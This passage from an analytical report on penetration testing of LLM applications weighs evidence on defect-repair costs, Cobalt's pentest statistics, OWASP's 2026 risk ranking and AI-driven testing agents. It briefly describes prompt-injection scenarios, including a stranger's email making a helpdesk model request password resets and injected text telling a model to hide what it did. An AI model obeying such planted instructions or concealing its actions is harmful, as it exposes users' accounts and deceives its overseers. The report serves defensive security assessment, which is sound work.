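The claim also has a real source in the engineer Barry Boehm, who reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. In 1981 he published a cost curve with data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about a hundredfold on large projects and much less on small ones. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation to Boehm's work. They found a few newer reports of steep increases, including from Nortel and NASA, but couldn't get the data behind them.

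So they tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded when each defect was introduced and removed. The table gives the median minutes per defect.

| Where the defect arose | Removed at the first review | Removed in system testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | 1.8 |
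| Design | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Code | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |

Delay made a statistically significant difference in only one comparison, where planning defects took three times as long to fix in unit testing as at the first review. Most of the other median fix times rose somewhat by system testing, and fix times varied so widely that the study could have missed a modest effect. These results are strong evidence against a hundredfold increase in fix time before release, but only weak evidence that delay has no effect.

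It also leaves out the cases that matter most for a penetration test. The data stop at delivery, so they don't cover repairs to live software. The projects were mostly small, with a median of six people and about 60 days, and all used a disciplined method developed by the employer of two of the researchers. About a quarter of the defects were in documentation, and nobody recorded severity. Menzies and colleagues say that a bad decision in a large system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change later.

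Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), a newsletter by the programmer Hillel Wayne, reaches about the same conclusion. Wayne says the IBM study doesn't exist, but thinks the research tentatively suggests that the few most expensive bugs tend to be design problems. Vendors are less careful. For example, AWS calls the savings from early repair well established and cites an IBM report on data breaches, but the cost of a breach is different from the cost of a repair.

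### Does this apply to a flaw in an LLM application?

How much early testing helps depends on the flaw. Several repairs in this report, such as removing the send function from the helpdesk's mail tool or allowing images only from the company's own servers, are small changes that take little more work after launch than before it.

Other repairs get harder with time. If the connector copied 50,000 documents without their access lists, the company has to import them all again. Splitting one model call into four changes every prompt and makes the saved model tests obsolete. Employees may also have got used to telling the assistant to "do what the supplier asks", an option they would not have missed if the original design had excluded it. These are reasons to expect a larger delay effect than in the 171 projects, but they are not measurements, and the data from those projects end years before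 companies were building applications like this one.

A security flaw also costs something while it waits, which the minutes in a repair log don't include. Suppose a repair costs *R* at any stage, the flaw is live for *m* months, and each month brings a chance *q* of an attack that costs *L*. The expected total is:

*R* + *mqL*

If a repair costs €10,000 and an unrepaired flaw has a 2% chance each month of causing a €100,000 loss, each month of waiting adds €2,000 in expected losses, which equal the cost of the repair after five months. But the months of waiting count only from launch, so this calculation is a good reason to test the release candidate properly, not to review the design diagram six months earlier.

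The case for reviewing the diagram has to rest on how little time it takes. Suppose two people spend half a day each on it and have a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise surface in the release candidate. The review then saves time on average if the late repair would take more than five extra days. Re-importing the document store or splitting up the model could easily take that long, though moving the account name into the login session probably wouldn't. Early work can also go to waste, since a team may drop the reset tool before anyone builds it, which is a reason to keep the first review short and spend more time once the design has settled.

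## How far can the results of these tests be trusted?

Single cases such as Lilli and Comet can't show how common serious flaws are or how often companies repair them. The largest public set of results comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 tests that Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, together with a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners.

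In tests of AI and LLM applications, 32% of findings had a high-risk rating, compared with 12% across all tests. Clients had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, which was the lowest share for any type of test but up from 21% in Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025).

### What the Cobalt figures leave open

The 32% is a share of findings, so it depends on how many minor faults testers report as well as how many serious ones. If testers find 3 high-risk faults and 22 lesser ones in an ordinary website, 12% of the findings are high-risk. If they find 3 high-risk faults but only 6 lesser ones in an LLM application, the share is 33%, even though the number of high-risk faults is the same. Testers have had decades to compile lists of minor faults in websites, which may explain part of the gap.

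The sample also includes only applications that companies chose and paid Cobalt to test. Careful companies may be more likely to buy tests, which would make the sample safer than average. But companies may also pick their riskiest applications, which would make it less safe. The figures can't show which effect is larger.

The severity ratings come from Cobalt's own tests, and the people who found each weakness presumably also rated it. Experts can disagree widely about a rating, as they did over the Eurostar chatbot. If testers rated every successful prompt injection as high risk, regardless of what the model could access, the 32% would partly reflect that habit.

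The figures also don't separate design flaws from coding bugs and faults in the model, which makes the low repair rate harder to interpret. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman blames the rate largely on "issues within LLM models themselves", which security teams often can't fix. If he is right, many of the open findings are model faults, which doesn't fit Brauchler's experience that the most damaging risks rarely come from the model. But Ollman also advises companies to block the models' access to data, which is a design change. Some clients may be leaving findings open because they are waiting for a better model when narrower permissions would be enough.

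A design can still be flawed after a finding is marked as resolved. Some clients may close a finding after adding a filter that stops only the tester's message.

Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports that the average time to resolve an AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. This average includes only resolved findings, so it can rise even if teams are no slower, because they have started on harder problems. This is roughly Cobalt's own explanation. For example, suppose there were 100 similar findings each year, and clients resolved the 21 easiest in an average of 19 days in the first year, then 38 in an average of 36 days in the second. If the easiest 21 still took 19 days on average, the other 17 took an average of about 57.

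Cyentia recommends a different measure, the half-life, which is the time a team takes to resolve half its high-risk findings. Unlike the average, it takes account of findings that nobody has resolved. Across all types of test, it was 10 days for the top teams and 249 for the slowest tenth. If a team with half-life *H* works at a steady rate, the share of its findings still open after *t* days is:

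2^(−*t*/*H*)

After 30 days, a top team would still have 12.5% of its high-risk findings open, while a slow team would have 92%. A buyer can calculate its half-life from its own records, which avoids most of the problems with comparing companies.

The survey is weaker evidence than the test data. One in five organisations said they had had an LLM security incident in the past year, but another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 57%, even if every definite answer was correct. Answers also varied by role. While 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, only 15% of practitioners said the same.

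### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP's August 2026 list covers a much wider range of applications than Cobalt's clients. Its earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For this one, according to the software security company ReversingLabs, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 contained enough detail for classifiers to sort.

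The incidents counted for a quarter of each risk's final score and the practitioners' vote for three quarters. OWASP's reason was that the list is a consensus product, and one unusual year of incident data could otherwise override hundreds of practitioners. Suppose both parts use a scale from 0 to 10, with *v* for the vote and *d* for the incident data. The score is then:

0.75*v* + 0.25*d*

A risk with 10 from the voters and 1 from the incident data would score 7.75. A risk with 10 from the incident data would need more than 7 from the voters to overtake it. So the data can move a risk up or down a few places but can't easily displace the voters' top choice.

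The table gives the order that SC Media reports, with an example of each risk from the helpdesk assistant before its redesign.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example in the helpdesk assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A stranger's email makes the model request a password reset |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | An employee gets an answer drawn from a colleague's salary letter |
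| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The reset tool works for every account |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An attacker tampers with a software library before the company installs it |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | A colleague plants false advice in the document store |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One user runs up an enormous bill for model calls |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The model invents a rule about passwords |
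| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | An answer reveals the ticket system's access key |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search returns passages from a collection the user may not read |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The chat page loads an image from a stranger's server |

A company shouldn't use this order as its own list of priorities. Improper output handling fell to last place, yet it let Quarkslab's testers reach an administrator's account. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the category dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, and that output handling was still not safe.

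The vote closely matched the incidents on sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of Zenity, in a comment for OWASP, says the match was clearest on excessive agency. But Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency should rank so high. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults. Because nobody can approve in advance what an agent will do, he said, companies should improve their feedback instead of adding controls.

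Better feedback would help with some failures. If the helpdesk assistant began to open false tickets, a quick alert and an automatic correction would be enough. But feedback would help much less after a stranger had used a reset link to read the finance director's mail, because no correction can make that mail secret again.

### Is prompt injection overrated?

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to teams' efforts to stop it, and Patel agrees that a low count can mean that defences are working. Another explanation is that practitioners overrate the risk. Patel comes close to this view too when he says that the vote measures what people worry about rather than the harm done, which incidents measure.

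If defences explain the low count of injection incidents, companies with weak defences should have many more incidents than companies with strong ones. If the risk is overrated, even poorly defended companies should have few. The published counts don't separate the two groups, so they can't show which explanation is right.

The way databases record incidents could also produce a low count even if neither explanation is right. When a planted email makes an assistant leak customer records, whoever classifies the case might reasonably file it under disclosure or excessive agency. Vulnerability databases mostly list faults in published software, so a flaw in one company's private chatbot may never get an entry. The victim may not notice the attack, particularly if the injected text includes instructions for the model to hide what it did.

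The incident record also covers older applications. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up its list, but that agents with memory and permissions had become the norm by 2026. An injection into a chatbot without tools seldom causes reportable harm. The number of reported incidents may rise as more agents get access to email and payments, even if injections succeed less often.

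In Cobalt's survey, 34% of organisations that reported AI-related incidents named prompt injection. That put it fifth, behind shadow AI (staff using AI tools without approval) at 44%, poisoning and improper output handling at 41% each, and supply chain faults at 35%. If the organisations answering this question were the one in five that had an LLM incident, there were only about 90 of them, so the margin of error on the 34% is roughly ten percentage points and the order could easily be different. It is also hard to believe that four in ten had confirmed a case of poisoning, because poisoning is very difficult to detect.

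This is good evidence that prompt injection isn't the most frequent cause of recorded harm, but weak evidence about how dangerous it is for a particular application. The uncertainty matters most for spending on detectors, which are worth little if attacks are rare. Narrower permissions are easier to justify because they also limit the damage from a model's own mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that misinformation was among the leading risks by number of incidents, although voters didn't rank it highly.

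OWASP's Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The contest and benchmark results described earlier don't clearly support him, since the newest models resisted injections far better than older ones, but the benchmarks mostly used existing attacks.

### What a clean report can miss

A successful attack that other people can repeat proves that a weakness exists, but a test that finds nothing proves much less, because the tester may have looked in the wrong place or run out of time.

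Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *b* that its application has a serious flaw. The test covers a share *c* of the places where the flaw could be, and the testers find a flaw in a covered place with probability *d*. If they report nothing, the probability that the flaw exists is still:

*b*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *bcd*)

With *b* = 50%, *c* = 100% and *d* = 80%, a clean report lowers the probability to about 17%. If the scope covers only half of the places, the probability falls only to about 38%. Leaving the support mailbox out of scope could easily have that effect for the helpdesk assistant, because the mailbox was the route to its worst flaw. A report should therefore list the sources, tools and user accounts that the testers did not try, so that readers don't assume they are safe.

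Time limits matter most for combinations of faults. The helpdesk matrix has eleven cells with a possible harm, which gives 55 pairs. At one hour per pair, a single tester would need more than a working week to try them all, without testing any groups of three. Testers therefore have to choose the pairs that look most promising, which leaves the rest for attackers to try without a time limit.

A company can get a rough idea of what its testers missed by hiring two teams that don't share their results. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

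*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If one team lists 8 flaws, the other lists 6, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12. The teams have found 10 different flaws between them, so about two remain. The real total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. A flaw that is hard for one team to find will often be hard for the other. Two tests cost about twice as much as one, so using two teams makes more sense for a payment system than for a canteen chatbot.

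No test can include an attack nobody has thought of. The stub test avoids this limit for attacks that work by fooling the model, because the stub already outputs the worst possible request. It doesn't help with attacks that bypass the model, such as one that exploits the database flaw in Lilli. To find those, testers still depend on known techniques and their own ingenuity.

Finally, a report describes the application as it was during the test. Suppose the company makes four changes a month to the model, documents or tools, and each change has an independent 2% chance of opening a serious flaw. After six months and 24 changes, the chance of at least one new flaw is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. Customers can learn rather little about the current product from a year-old clean report. The parts of the test that the company can rerun after each change stay useful for longer.

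### Human testers and automated ones

Besides conventional scanners, automated testing now includes AI agents that plan an attack and adapt it to what they find. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) divides LLM-based testing into work in which a person steers the model and systems that run entirely on their own. It attributes LLMs' unexpected success partly to the amount of pattern-matching in penetration testing, which they do well, and partly to cheap access to capable models.

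OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (October 2026) compares human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attack required but didn't eliminate it. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while a person could guide an attack more quietly. Since AI did much of the work in both cases, the comparison doesn't show how either approach compares with an expert working alone.

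An autonomous agent testing the live helpdesk might open thousands of tickets and lock staff out of their accounts, so it should run on a copy of the system. A noisy attack is also a poor test of monitoring, because it doesn't show whether the company would notice a careful intruder. The human-guided approach tests this better.

Cobalt's surveys suggest that security teams have lost confidence in fully automated testing. Muncaster reports that the share of organisations relying entirely on automation fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. Nearly half (47%) now prefer a hybrid approach in which people support AI testing, and 78% said that fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities.

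It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Cobalt's *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026) describes the 20-point drop as a change in the preferred approach, which may differ from what organisations do. The 78% is the share of teams that have experienced a miss, so it would include a team that found only one critical flaw its scanner had overlooked in ten years. It doesn't measure how many flaws the tools miss. People miss flaws too, including, by CodeWall's account, the outside testers McKinsey had hired before Lilli's database flaw came to light.

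AI agents do better in direct measurements. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, AI models solved 9 of 10 challenges. Each challenge contained a flag, a hidden piece of text, and finding it proved that the attack had worked. Irregular explains that this clear goal kept the agents going after partial progress, and that results in real tests would be less clear-cut because success there is a matter of degree. A real application may also lack the flaw an agent is looking for, so the agent has no obvious point at which to stop.

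All the models that Irregular tested solved the same nine challenges. With so few challenges this may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that AI testers from two different companies will each find what the other misses. A single run isn't enough to judge one agent either. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* ran four models 100 times each, with the same instructions and against an identical system, to measure their consistency.

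Irregular reports the expected cost per success, which is *a*/*p* if one run costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*. A $4 run that works one time in five therefore costs $20 per success. In a real test, somebody also has to check the reports. Suppose a $20 run produces 30 reports, of which 3 are genuine, and an engineer spends $50 worth of time checking each report. The total is $1,520, or about $507 per genuine flaw, and nearly all of it is for the engineer's time. CodeWall's figure of $20 for Lilli counted only the use of the model.

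Cobalt's chief information security officer, Andrew Obadiaru, argues that LLM vulnerabilities depend on context and that tools can't detect them without "an architectural understanding of the application". This is a sound objection to a scanner that has access only to the chat page. It is less convincing against an agent that has the source code, the prompt template and the data flow drawing, which a company can supply just as it would to a human tester. Someone still has to establish what the company intended. If an agent finds that support staff can reset other people's passwords, for example, only the company can say whether that is part of their job.

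For the helpdesk, automation makes most sense for checks that have to run many times, such as the saved attacks and the two-account test. People can then spend their time testing the boundaries between components and deciding which findings matter. Many companies may not assign people to this work. In Cobalt's survey, 60% of security professionals said they needed stronger LLM testing, while 42% planned to increase human-led red teaming.

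### Who produces the evidence?

Most published findings about flaws in LLM applications come from firms that sell testing or security products. These firms benefit when readers believe that serious flaws are common, and they choose which cases to publish. Their conclusions also match what they sell. Cobalt, which sells human testing, reports falling trust in automation, while CodeWall, which sells automated tests, publicised an agent's success where human testers had failed.

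Outside analysis only partly removes security companies' influence on the results. Cyentia analysed Cobalt's data independently, but Cobalt's testers had already decided what to look for and how to record it. OWASP is non-profit, but security companies sponsor its AI project. Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list, is also an executive at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*).

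Commercial interests affect some claims more than others. Anyone can check Trail of Bits' findings about Ask Astro because the code is public. Google and Perplexity had no reason to exaggerate flaws they fixed in their own products. Totals and trends, such as the unconfirmed figures about Lilli or Cobalt's repair rates, deserve more caution because outsiders can't inspect the records behind them.

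Independent evidence comes from government bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which have measured how often attacks succeed, and from university researchers, who have tested poisoning, access controls and redesigned agents. Sometimes this work directly supports a vendor's claim, as *GitInject* did for Aikido's findings about build pipelines. But most of the independent studies use benchmarks or purpose-built applications, and none measures how many flaws in companies' live applications come from the design. The evidence on that question is still mostly the experience of practitioners such as Brauchler, Lynch and Harang.
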